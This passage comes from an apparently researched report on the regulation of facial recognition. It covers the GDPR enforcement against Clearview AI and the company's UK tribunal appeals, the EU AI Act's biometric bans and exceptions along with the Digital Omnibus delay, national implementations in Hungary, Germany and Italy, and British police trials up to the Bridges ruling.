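Police and their suppliers argue that face recognition finds violent criminals, trafficking victims and missing children, and that errors come from bad investigation, which training can fix. The wrongful arrests partly support the argument about errors. In most of those cases, checking an alibi or making a phone call would have cleared the suspect, and Detroit's rules would have prevented several of the arrests while still allowing searches.

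The evidence of benefit is weaker than police claims suggest, but not negligible. Tracol, citing the US Commission on Civil Rights, writes that the benefits lack clear quantifiable evidence. He also reports that Austrian police used retrospective facial recognition 581 times and identified 83 suspects, about one for every seven searches. The figure does not show how many of the 83 were guilty or how many police would have found anyway. Austin's 13 requests led to some arrests and San Francisco's five led to none, but these numbers are too small to support either side.

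Defenders of the technology can also compare the 15 known wrongful arrests with the number of searches. New York police alone ran about 22,000 searches between 2017 and 2021. This comparison gives only a lower limit on the error rate, since it counts only the wrongful arrests that came to light, usually because the person had a strong alibi and a lawyer.

The police argument is therefore stronger against bans than against warrant and corroboration rules, which still allow the searches that produce most of the claimed benefit. It also gives little support for live scanning of crowds, where false alerts fall on people nobody suspects. Supporters of bans reply that police evade rules. The outsourced searches support this claim, but police evaded the bans too.

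Nobody seems to have measured what the bans did to crime or to the number of searches. Tracol, writing six years after San Francisco's vote, recommends such a study. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reports that the sponsors of a new bill in New Jersey first want to understand how the police use the technology.

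## Data protection cases against Clearview AI

While American cities were drafting rules for their own police, European regulators could already apply the GDPR to companies. The law had applied for 20 months when the press exposed Clearview in January 2020. Five national regulators went on to fine the company a total of almost €100 million, but none is known to have collected any of it.

### Rules that already applied

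The GDPR covers almost any handling of personal data, including copying it from a web page and storing it. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows them to be uniquely identified. Article 9 puts such data in a special category and bans its use for identification unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, which Clearview had not asked anyone to give.

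Companies sued in Illinois had argued that a law excluding photographs must also exclude templates made from them. The GDPR's definition makes that argument hard to make. In *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the first British ruling on the company, the First-tier Tribunal classed the scraped pictures as personal data and the face templates as special category data. The GDPR also has an exception for data that people have plainly made public themselves. It gives Clearview limited help, because someone who posts a holiday picture has not published a template, and other people post many of the pictures.

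Under the GDPR, a company with no office in the EU must still comply if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people there or, under Article 3(2)(b), to monitoring their behavior there. Clearview offered no goods or services to ordinary Europeans, so the cases against it depended on the monitoring rule. That rule is based on where the monitored people are, so it can apply to a company with no customers in Europe, whereas Vermont's suit failed for lack of local customers.

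### From complaints to fines

The first European case began in early 2020, when Matthias Marx, a German computer scientist, complained to Hamburg's regulator. In January 2021 the regulator told Clearview to delete his face template, but did not tell it to delete anyone else's.

A broader challenge came on 27 May 2021, 16 months after the exposure, when four groups accused the company of stockpiling biometric data on more than 3 billion people, according to Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021). Privacy International, one of the four, reports in *Clearview and the long arm of the law* that they and others complained in five jurisdictions, and that regulators in all five found the company's conduct illegal.

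The GDPR normally gives a cross-border case to one lead authority, in the country where the company has its main European office. Clearview had no such office, so each country's authority could act, but only for its own territory.

| Country | Decision | Months after exposure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 February 2021 | 12 | None; findings and recommendations |
| Australia | 14 October 2021 | 21 | None; order to stop and delete |
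| Italy | 10 February 2022 | 25 | €20 million |
| Britain | 18 May 2022 | 28 | £7,552,800 (€9 million) |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | 30 | €20 million |
| France | 17 October 2022 | 33 | €20 million |
| Austria | May 2023 | 40 | None; order to delete the complainant's data |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | 52 | €30.5 million |

France's regulator, the CNIL, began receiving complaints from individuals in May 2020. In late 2021 it gave Clearview two months to stop collecting pictures of people in France and to delete those it already had. Clearview did not reply. In October 2022 the CNIL fined Clearview and issued a second order, with a charge of €100,000 for each day past the new deadline. In the spring of 2023 it charged the company €5.2 million for the missed days.

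The Dutch authority took the longest, announcing its decision on 3 September 2024. It threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. Three regulators had already fined Clearview €20 million each, the most the GDPR allows for a single infringement by a company with annual turnover below €500 million, but the fines had clearly not changed what the company did.

### Canada and Australia

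Canada's regulators were faster. The federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta reported after 12 months that Clearview had needed consent to collect images of Canadians' faces. The company had left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation, but it refused to delete the images. Only the three provincial commissioners had the power to order deletion, and they issued binding orders in December 2021.

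Clearview went to court, and a British Columbia judge upheld that province's order in December 2024. In May 2025 an Alberta judge agreed that the province had jurisdiction, but found its rules on publicly available information so narrow that they breached the constitutional protection of free expression. Clearview was still involved in appeals in Britain and Canada that autumn, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

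Australia's regulator gave Clearview 90 days to delete its pictures of Australians. An appeals tribunal largely confirmed in May 2023 that Australian law applied, and Clearview dropped its challenge that August, leaving the order in force. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner announced that she would take no further action to enforce it, citing investigations and lawsuits elsewhere among her reasons. The order did not lead to any confirmed deletion.

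### Why nobody collected

Because Clearview has no European office, every authority could act against it, but it also has no bank account, staff or premises in the EU that a court could reach. To collect in the United States, a regulator would need an American court to enforce the fine, and American courts generally decline to enforce foreign penalties. New York, where Clearview has its headquarters, excludes fines from its statute on recognising foreign judgments. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, the company's chief legal officer called it unenforceable, and so far he has been right.

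Clearview probably couldn't have paid anyway. The four EU fines total €90.5 million, more than 40 percent of the company's January 2024 valuation, and the mediator in the American class action had attested that Clearview could not pay even tens of millions. Raising the amount has little effect on a company in this position, because the expected cost of a fine is its size multiplied by the chance of collection, which was close to zero.

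Regulators then turned from Clearview's assets to its directors. The Dutch authority said it was examining whether they were personally liable, arguing that they knew of the violations and could have stopped them. The Austrian privacy group noyb, one of the four complainants of 2021, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers on 28 October 2025, 69 months after the exposure. The GDPR lets member states add their own criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some deliberate misuse of data.

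Some headlines described the criminal complaint as charges, but a complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate. Its advantage is that a conviction could be enforced against a manager who travels to Europe, whereas a fine is hard to collect from a company without European assets. Noyb said that Clearview had ignored the EU decisions and had contested only the British one in court. The best judicial account of how far EU law reaches Clearview therefore comes from the British case, although the UK has left the EU.

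### The British fine and the first appeal

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened a joint investigation into Clearview with the Australian regulator in July 2020. DecisionMarketing's *Red faces at ICO as Clearview AI overturns £7.5m fine* reports that the ICO first proposed a penalty of £17 million and cut it by more than half six months later. The ICO dated its notices 18 May 2022 and announced them on 23 May. Biometric Update's *UK ICO seeks to appeal data privacy decision on Clearview AI* reports that the ICO also ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' data from the public internet and to delete what it held.

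The notices alleged, among other things, that Clearview had no lawful basis for using the data, told nobody about it, and had not assessed the risks beforehand. Clearview denied every breach when it appealed on 29 June 2022. It also argued that the Commissioner had no power over it, and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, considered that question first.

The hearing ended on 23 November 2022, but the tribunal did not rule until 17 October 2023, and the judge apologised for the delay. Most of the reasoning favoured the regulator. The tribunal held that a description of someone's behaviour will contain a verb. A name or a height is not behaviour, but where people are, what they are doing or carrying and whom they associate with all are, so identifying someone is not in itself monitoring. But Clearview's customers went beyond identification, using the results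 to find people, gather evidence and decide what to do about them.

The tribunal held that Article 3(2)(b) applied because Clearview's work was "related to" its customers' monitoring, which could not have happened without the gallery. It found that Clearview did not monitor anyone itself. Clearview stored similar templates close together to speed up searches, and the judges called this "an automated, mathematical exercise" that revealed nothing about what people did.

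The regulator lost on a different article, which excludes from the GDPR any processing "in the course of an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law". Both sides accepted that a foreign government's own police work falls outside that scope. Clearview's general counsel testified that all its customers were criminal law enforcement or national security bodies, or their contractors, and the Commissioner called no witness to contradict him. The tribunal concluded that the company's processing was exempt because its customers' activities were.

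The tribunal's reasoning is weak where it extends the customers' exemption to Clearview. The evidence established who the customers were, but whether their exemption covers a private supplier is a question of law, and the tribunal gave little separate reasoning on it. Clearview had this defence in Britain because American litigation had pressed it to drop its private customers and commit to limits on its business in the United States.

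### The Upper Tribunal's reversal

The Commissioner's appeal took almost 20 months to reach a hearing, in June 2025. On 6 October, in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), three Upper Tribunal judges upheld three of the Commissioner's four grounds of appeal and set the first ruling aside. They read the exemption as covering only activities over which the EU's member states have kept control. A private company does not qualify just because its work intersects with that of a foreign police force. The judges also rejected the Commissioner's broader reading of the exemption.

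The Upper Tribunal went further than the First-tier Tribunal on monitoring. It held that monitoring includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data with a view to later profiling, even if somebody else does the profiling and no person is watching. Clearview describes its service as a search engine, and this reading is broad enough to raise the question of why an ordinary search engine isn't monitoring too. The difference has to be purpose. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, which the First-tier Tribunal summarised, not all online collection counts as monitoring, and it depends on why the company gathers the data. Clearview gathers faces so that police can investigate the people they belong to. The line will be harder to draw for companies with mixed purposes.

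The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the alleged breaches, on the basis that the Commissioner had the power to act. Before that hearing took place, the tribunal gave Clearview permission on 19 December 2025 to go to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

### Three grounds in the Court of Appeal

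The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo takes the three grounds of appeal from the written argument of Privacy International, which intervened on the regulator's side, so this account of Clearview's case relies partly on an opponent's description.

The first ground is whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour. The company says it does not, and the First-tier Tribunal's findings give it some support. Its software compares faces, its staff do not see the results, and its customers draw any conclusions about a person. The regulator argues for a broader reading, under which building a searchable gallery for investigators already counts as monitoring.

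The second ground is whether Clearview's processing is "related to" monitoring by its customers, and both tribunals found that it is. The regulator's best argument is that if the words covered only companies that do their own monitoring, any firm could escape the GDPR by collecting the data itself and leaving the monitoring to a separate company.

Clearview's third ground again relies on the exemption for services to foreign states. The argument isn't frivolous, because regulating a state's contractor may indirectly restrict the state. If police in Panama, where Clearview has had customers, scraped British faces themselves, British data protection law would not apply to them. Privacy International replies that only states can claim the protection international law gives them. Its *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* adds that agencies could otherwise hand intrusive work to private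 firms that no law covered. The first tribunal found that Clearview alone decides what goes into the gallery and builds it before any particular police force searches it, which strengthens this reply.

Privacy International argues that Clearview's appeal must fail if the company itself monitors people, because it claims no immunity for its own activities. So Clearview has to win the first ground of appeal and either the second or the third.

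No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which will consider for the first time whether the company broke the law. The regulator issued the fine 22 months after opening its investigation, and by the October hearing the dispute over whether it was entitled to do so had lasted another 53 months.

### The deletion orders

Clearview also told the Court of Appeal that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This is partly credible, because the First-tier Tribunal found that the company cannot tell where the person in a picture lives. Only about 2 percent of its images had location data in January 2022, and those data show where a picture was taken, which may not be where the person lives. An order to delete the data of every British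 resident could, if taken literally, require Clearview to delete nearly everyone's data.

After its May 2022 settlement in Illinois, Clearview blocked searches of pictures whose location data placed them in the state. It also stopped making templates from images on servers with Illinois addresses, or on websites with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in the address. These filters miss most pictures of Illinois residents. The tribunal found that the company took no comparable steps for pictures with British location data, although it had the technical capacity. The most likely explanation is that an Illinois court could punish Clearview for breaking its settlement, while European regulators had no comparable power over it.

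Meanwhile, Clearview's gallery kept growing. It held more than 20 billion images in October 2022, five months after the British order, and *60 miliard tváří*, an article by Vlačihová on a Czech news site, gives a later figure of 60 billion faces. Clearview can delete images, since it routinely discards pictures without faces, but no regulator has confirmed that it deleted those of any country's residents.

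### A closed market

Enforcement did more to keep Clearview from selling in Europe than to make it delete data. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal found that the company had no clients in Britain or the EU. Being shut out of some of the world's richest police markets is a real loss for a company that offered free trials so widely.

The fines only partly explain why agencies stopped using Clearview. British agencies ran 721 searches in a trial that began in June 2019 and ended in March 2020, 26 months before the British fine. The tribunal could not establish why the trial ended. Bad publicity may have ended it, or Clearview's database may have held too few British faces to be useful.

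Action against Clearview's customers was probably more effective than action against the company, because a regulator that cannot reach a foreign seller can still reach domestic buyers. In February 2021, 13 months after the exposure and a year before Italy's fine, Sweden's regulator fined the country's police authority 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. The fine was about one-eightieth of Italy's, but the police had to answer to the regulator. In 2024 the Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect heavy fines.

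This protects Europeans from searches by their own police, but not by foreign police. The First-tier Tribunal noted that the service could affect UK residents even if it had no British customers, because an overseas force can search the gallery for a suspect who lives in Britain. The cases did not discourage investment in the product either. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes an AI tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates.

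That tool could weaken Clearview's position in any later case. The first tribunal accepted that the company does not monitor people, largely because its customers, not its software, worked out who someone's friends were and what they did. A product that compiled this information itself would come much closer to the tribunal's definition of monitoring. The pending appeal concerns the service as it stood in May 2022, so a regulator would have to start a new case to make this argument.

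## The EU AI Act's rules on biometrics

While national regulators were pursuing Clearview under the GDPR, the EU was writing a general law on AI. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on a longer list of "high-risk" systems, and sets lighter rules or none for most of the rest. Face recognition falls under both the bans and the high-risk duties. How far the police could use it on crowds was one of the last points negotiators settled.

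### From a temporary ban to a list of exceptions

The earliest version of the rules was the strictest. In mid-January 2020, journalists obtained a draft white paper by the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The draft considered banning face recognition in public places for three to five years, for both companies and public authorities, while officials worked out how to assess the technology and manage its risks. This was close to Collingridge's advice, since a temporary ban is easy to undo and gives regulators time to learn. But in the same draft, officials worried that such a far-reaching step would hold the technology back, and they preferred to rely on the GDPR. The Clearview story broke a few days after the leak, but the final white paper of 19 February 2020 left out the ban and promised a European debate instead.

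The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 15 months after the exposure. The proposal banned live identification by police in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of crime, preventing imminent threats and tracing suspects in 32 categories of offence. The exceptions were a compromise between interior ministries, which wanted the tool for kidnappings and terrorism, and critics, who objected to scanning everybody to find a few people. In June 2021 the EU's data protection bodies jointly asked for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public places, and in October the European Parliament did the same in a non-binding resolution.

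The Act needed the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Governments consider policing their own responsibility. The position they adopted on 6 December 2022 kept the exceptions to the proposed ban on live identification in public places and added one for threats to critical infrastructure. On 14 June 2023 the Parliament voted for a complete ban, by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions. The majority saw live identification as mass surveillance that would deter people from protesting. The centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to restore exceptions for missing people and terrorist attacks.

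The Parliament's text also added to the Commission's proposal a ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping. The ban targeted Clearview's method and came almost 41 months after the company's exposure.

Negotiators began their final talks on 6 December 2023 and reached a deal late on 8 December. The Parliament gave up its complete ban on live identification and got a shorter list of exceptions with tighter conditions. I think the scraping ban survived because regulators in several countries had already found Clearview's conduct illegal and no government defended it, whereas many interior ministries wanted live identification. The negotiators were also short of time, because an unfinished law would have passed to a new Parliament after the European elections of June 2024.

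The two institutions signed the Act on 13 June 2024, just under 38 months after the proposal. Some of that time went to a separate dispute about general-purpose models, set off by the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans applied first, from 2 February 2025, because companies could comply with them without waiting for technical standards. The scraping ban took effect 60 months after Clearview's exposure and 162 months after the Carnegie Mellon demonstration.

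### What Article 5 bans

The bans are in Article 5, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its current text. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits selling or using AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". This ban has no exception for the police and does not depend on national law.

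The ban covers only "untargeted" scraping, which leaves room to collect pictures of particular people, and "create or expand" does not clearly cover searching an existing database. More importantly, the ban probably does not reach Clearview. The Act binds a company outside the EU if it puts its system on the EU market or its customers use the system's output there, and by 2023 Clearview had no customers in the EU. The GDPR's monitoring rule reaches further. PimEyes is a more obvious target for the new ban, since anyone in Europe can use it.

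Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the use of live identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, which include privately owned ones such as shops and stadiums. There are three exceptions:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
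- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious offences listed in Annex II, if the country's law punishes it with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

The negotiators narrowed the third exception considerably, though it still covers drug trafficking and armed robbery. Annex II lists 16 categories of offence, whereas the Commission had proposed 32 and a lower threshold of three years.

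Police can rely on an exception only if their country has passed a law permitting live identification for that purpose, and a country may permit fewer purposes than the Act allows, or none. A police force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Each use needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority, who must be satisfied that the search is necessary and proportionate and must limit its time, place and targets. In an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the request is refused, they must stop and delete everything. They must also notify the data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products of each use. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person may be based "solely" on the system's output, a weak wording that several American states also use.

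The most useful condition is that the police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", which keeps watchlists short. In the earlier example of 10,000 passers-by, a watchlist of 10,000 gave about 100 false alerts, while a search for one named person would give 0.01. However, short watchlists do not address the objection that the cameras must still scan everybody.

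The ban also has gaps. It covers only law enforcement, so a shop that runs live facial recognition is subject to the GDPR instead. It restricts use but not manufacture, and the whole Act excludes national security. Treaty opt-outs can exempt Denmark and Ireland from the rules on police use. The definition of "real-time" includes "limited short delays" so that police cannot avoid the ban by briefly delaying the comparison, but it sets no maximum length for those delays.

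### Retrospective searches and the high-risk duties

A search after the event falls under a weaker rule, Article 26(10). Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must request permission, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They do not need permission to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. This exempts the most common search, in which a detective tries to identify someone from a still of them committing a crime. Maine and Massachusetts require probable cause or a court order for that search. The EU rule still forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, the threat of an offence or a missing person.

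Annex III lists remote biometric identification, both live and retrospective, among the high-risk uses. Face verification is exempt. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, train the system on representative data and test it against accuracy measures set in advance. Rite Aid, which filled its watchlist with poor-quality stills and never tested its system before using it, would have struggled to meet these requirements. Two trained people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for the police. This rule would probably give modest protection even where it applies, since Detroit's three sign-offs did not prevent Porcha Woodruff's arrest.

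These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but now begin 16 months later.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on untargeted scraping | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on live police identification, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking Article 5 | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on generators of non-consensual sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
| Permission for retrospective searches | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
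| Annex III duties on makers and users | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

### The Digital Omnibus

The change came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The amendment, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two reasons in its recitals for postponing the high-risk duties. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The Commission had asked European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

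The explanation is somewhat persuasive for biometrics. The maker of a face identification system may assess its own compliance if it follows official standards. Without them, it needs an outside assessor, and according to the recitals, biometric systems are currently the only kind in Annex III for which the EU has to define such assessors' tasks. For police systems, that assessor is the national supervisory authority. Some makers would therefore have needed certificates in August 2026 from bodies that did not exist.

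The lack of harmonised standards explains only part of the delay. The amendment postponed three whole sections of the Act, including the one containing Article 26(10), which requires police to get permission for some retrospective searches. A detective can apply to a judge without a harmonised standard, so lawmakers could have kept that rule on its original date and postponed only the duties that depend on standards.

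Critics had objected to the postponement from the start. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies expressed concern about its effect on fundamental rights and asked lawmakers to keep it short. Padella (2026) argued in *AI Act all'italiana* that the amendment had weakened the European guarantees just as Italy was writing exceptions to them. The 16-month delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can stay there, and its maker can keep selling identical units without meeting them, until someone significantly changes its design. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Until then, a police force has a reason to keep an old program instead of buying a more accurate one, and NIST's Grother lists keeping old programs as a risk.

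Lawmakers amended the Act far faster than they had passed it. The Parliament adopted its amendments to the proposal on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over products covered by EU safety law delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Council had promised in writing by 13 May to accept the agreed text, and that the Parliament passed it on 16 June. The two institutions signed it on 8 July, less than eight months after the proposal, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

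Lawmakers moved quickly mostly because of that deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that they separated the AI amendment from the rest of the package so that it would pass in time. The rest, including changes to the GDPR, had no such deadline and was still under negotiation when the amendment took effect. The amendment was also easier to agree on because it delayed rules rather than setting them. The high-risk duties will now apply more than 79 months after the Commission's proposal of April 2021.

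### The ban on sexual image generators

The amendment also contained a new ban, which was adopted quickly. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and the results caused an international outcry. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had not included a ban on such systems, but the Parliament and the Council added one while negotiating the postponement and signed it into law about six months after the outcry. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the ban's start date as 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the outcry.

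One of two new prohibitions covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for people with a legal right to generate it, such as police investigators or researchers testing a system's safeguards.

A company breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of using its system and it has no adequate safeguards to prevent them. The recitals list examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering what it produces. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Lawmakers thus avoided banning every image generator that somebody might abuse, but required companies to prevent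 predictable abuse. The recitals refer to "nudification" applications without naming Grok.

The ban was quick for several reasons. The victims could be identified and the pictures were public, unlike the harms that the Federal Trade Commission was asked to act on in 2012. Lawmakers could add to the existing list in Article 5, and a bill with a fixed deadline was already in progress. No police force or ministry wanted the product. Clearview's exposure in January 2020 had led to a ban on scraping, a practice with equally few defenders. But there was no AI Act to amend then, so the scraping ban had to wait for the whole law, which was signed almost 53 months after the exposure.

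The response looks slower when measured from an earlier event. Lawmakers signed the ban 84 months after DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs, went on sale in June 2019. A 2024 EU directive already required countries to criminalize publishing such images, and the 2026 rule added a duty on the tools' makers.

### What countries do with the exceptions

Hungary was the first serious test. In March 2025, six weeks after the bans began to apply, its parliament prohibited marches such as Budapest Pride and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended them. Attending was a petty offence punishable by a fine and is not on the Annex II list, so identifying the marchers live would have broken Article 5. But the police were to send pictures to a forensic institute for comparison, which may count as a retrospective search. Rights groups argued that the comparison could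 be quick enough to count as live.

If the search was retrospective, the Act gave the marchers almost no protection, because Article 26(10) did not yet apply, and it still does not. The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 with a very large crowd, and police later announced that they would not pursue the participants.

German police followed the wording of the exceptions more closely. In July 2025, Frankfurt police began live identification around the main railway station under a Hesse state law, looking for missing people, trafficking victims and people who posed a terrorist threat. The coalition that governed Germany from 2021 until May 2025 had called in its coalition agreement for the EU to rule out biometric recognition in public places.

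Italy changed course more visibly. In 2021 it imposed a moratorium on face recognition cameras in public places. In March 2026 Hermes Center (2026), a digital rights group, noted that Italian authorities could still use only retrospective searches, because the country had not passed the national law that live use requires. On 24 June the government sent parliament a draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Governo italiano, 2026). It covered live identification to prevent crime and to search for people, and according to Padella it also provided for databases of the faces of everyone attending certain public events.

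Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) reports that on 30 July a Commission spokesperson said the EU did not want AI used to control where people go in public places and called the Act "a clear ban". This overstated the law, because Article 5 has exceptions, which Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026) set out the next day. A committee of Italy's lower house nevertheless postponed its vote on the draft decree. Two parties in the governing coalition, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, argued over the text for a week, and the cabinet approved an amended version on 4 August. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) links the amendments to the Commission's warning.

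*Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) describes the final version of the decree. Prosecutors and judges share the job of authorising searches, depending on how urgent the case is. Police may keep video from squares, stadiums and marches, but may not compute face templates from it in advance. They may run face recognition on it only after a crime, and must delete the video after seven days. Retrospective searches may only confirm the identity of someone who is already a suspect. This is stricter than the Act, which doesn't even require authorisation for the initial search for a suspect.

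Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 appeared in the official gazette on 15 September and took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It lets police identify people live in the permitted cases with judicial authorisation, and it repeats the ban on databases made by mass scraping. McConvey's (2026) headline, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, suggests that cameras were running by 1 October, but the decree establishes only that police may use them, not that they had carried out an authorised search. Italian police thus gained the power to use live identification almost 20 months after the EU ban, with its exceptions, took effect.

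### Enforcement

The Commission published non-binding guidelines on Article 5 on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. They were available in all the EU's official languages only from 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. From 2 August 2025, authorities could fine companies up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No fine under Article 5 is known as of early December 2026.

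Slow preparation is part of the reason, since the late national authorities that lawmakers cited in the Omnibus are supposed to enforce the bans. Each country also decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so police could break the ban on live identification, which binds only law enforcement, without paying anything.

Other means of enforcement may work better. The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice, and an Italian judge who finds that the decree conflicts with Article 5 can refuse to apply it. The clearest effect so far came from a warning in a press statement, after which the Italian government rewrote a draft within five days. It is hard to know how much the warning contributed, because Forza Italia also wanted changes. But the coalition's dissenters could cite a binding text, and the government risked a court case if it ignored the law.

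### Restraint or permission

Supporters of the final Act say it restrains live identification because it bans the practice by default and requires a statute, a listed purpose and a judge's approval for every use. Amnesty International and other campaigners saw the December 2023 deal as a missed opportunity. A common complaint was that the Act legalises the practice it is supposed to prohibit by giving governments a ready-made list of acceptable uses.

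Both descriptions can be accurate because they use different baselines. The Act permits a great deal compared with what the Parliament voted for in June 2023. But EU police data law already allowed the use of biometric data only where it was strictly necessary, and normally only where a law authorised it. The Act adds to that law a closed list of purposes and a requirement that a judge approve each use, and it does not itself give any police force a new power.

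The political effect is closer to what the campaigners feared. A minister who wants live identification can now present it as implementing a European law, as the Italian government did. Article 5 did not require Italy to permit live identification, but the Act made the decree easier to defend. The Act also set limits that the decree's first draft appeared to exceed. It may therefore encourage live identification in countries that had no plans for it, while restricting governments that want more than its list allows.

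The authorisation requirement is mostly a formality if judges approve nearly every request. Under the Act, national authorities must report each year how many requests judges and independent authorities decided and what the results were, and the Commission must publish annual reports based on those figures.

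## Police use ahead of national law in Britain and the United States

British police and American federal agents have used face recognition without a national statute permitting it, relying on their general powers to investigate crime or enforce immigration law. German and Italian police, by contrast, needed a national statute before they could lawfully scan crowds, because the AI Act requires one. By the time legislators took an interest, the British and American agencies could cite arrests made with the technology, and their officers wanted to keep it. Britain's government has now promised a law on how police should use face recognition, after ministers had already decided that they should use it.

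### British trials

British police have tried out live facial recognition since 2015, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tested it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016. The *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report* counts ten test deployments by 2019, the last six with academic observers in the control rooms. South Wales Police began using the technology in May 2017 and had used it about 50 times by April 2019, scanning around 500,000 faces.

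Parliament did not vote on any of this. The Home Office helped pay for the South Wales system, and the force relied on its common law power to obtain and store information to prevent and detect crime.

Although these deployments were called trials, officers made arrests during them. On 21 December 2017 South Wales Police parked a van in Queen Street, a shopping street in Cardiff, and ran its cameras from 8 am to 4 pm. The three watchlists held 919 people in total, including effectively everyone the force suspected of a crime. The software produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers arrested two people.

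### What Bridges decided

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was in Queen Street that day and says he saw no warning until he was close to the van. He brought a claim in October 2018 with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He lost in the Divisional Court in September 2019 but won most of his appeal in the Court of Appeal, *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable*, on 11 August 2020, 39 months after the South Wales facial recognition trial began.

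The main question in the appeal was whether the rules on police use of the technology were precise enough; nobody disputed that the police had the power to use it. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means people must be able to find the rules and foresee roughly how officials will apply them. The judges found that the rules did not settle who could go on a watchlist, since one category, people "where intelligence is required", could cover anyone of interest to the police. They also found that the rules set no criteria for where the cameras could go.

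The appeal also succeeded on two other grounds. According to the court's press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the force had written its data protection assessment on the mistaken basis that the scans did not infringe anyone's privacy rights. It had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the judges noted there was no clear evidence of bias.

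Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him minor, because the system deleted his face data almost at once. He also lost on a narrower point about one of the force's policy documents. The court did not need to decide that point because the deployments came before the 2018 data protection statute.

The court accepted that a force's own published policy can count as "law" for this purpose, so a force could fix the main defect by writing a better policy, without waiting for Parliament. South Wales Police did not appeal.

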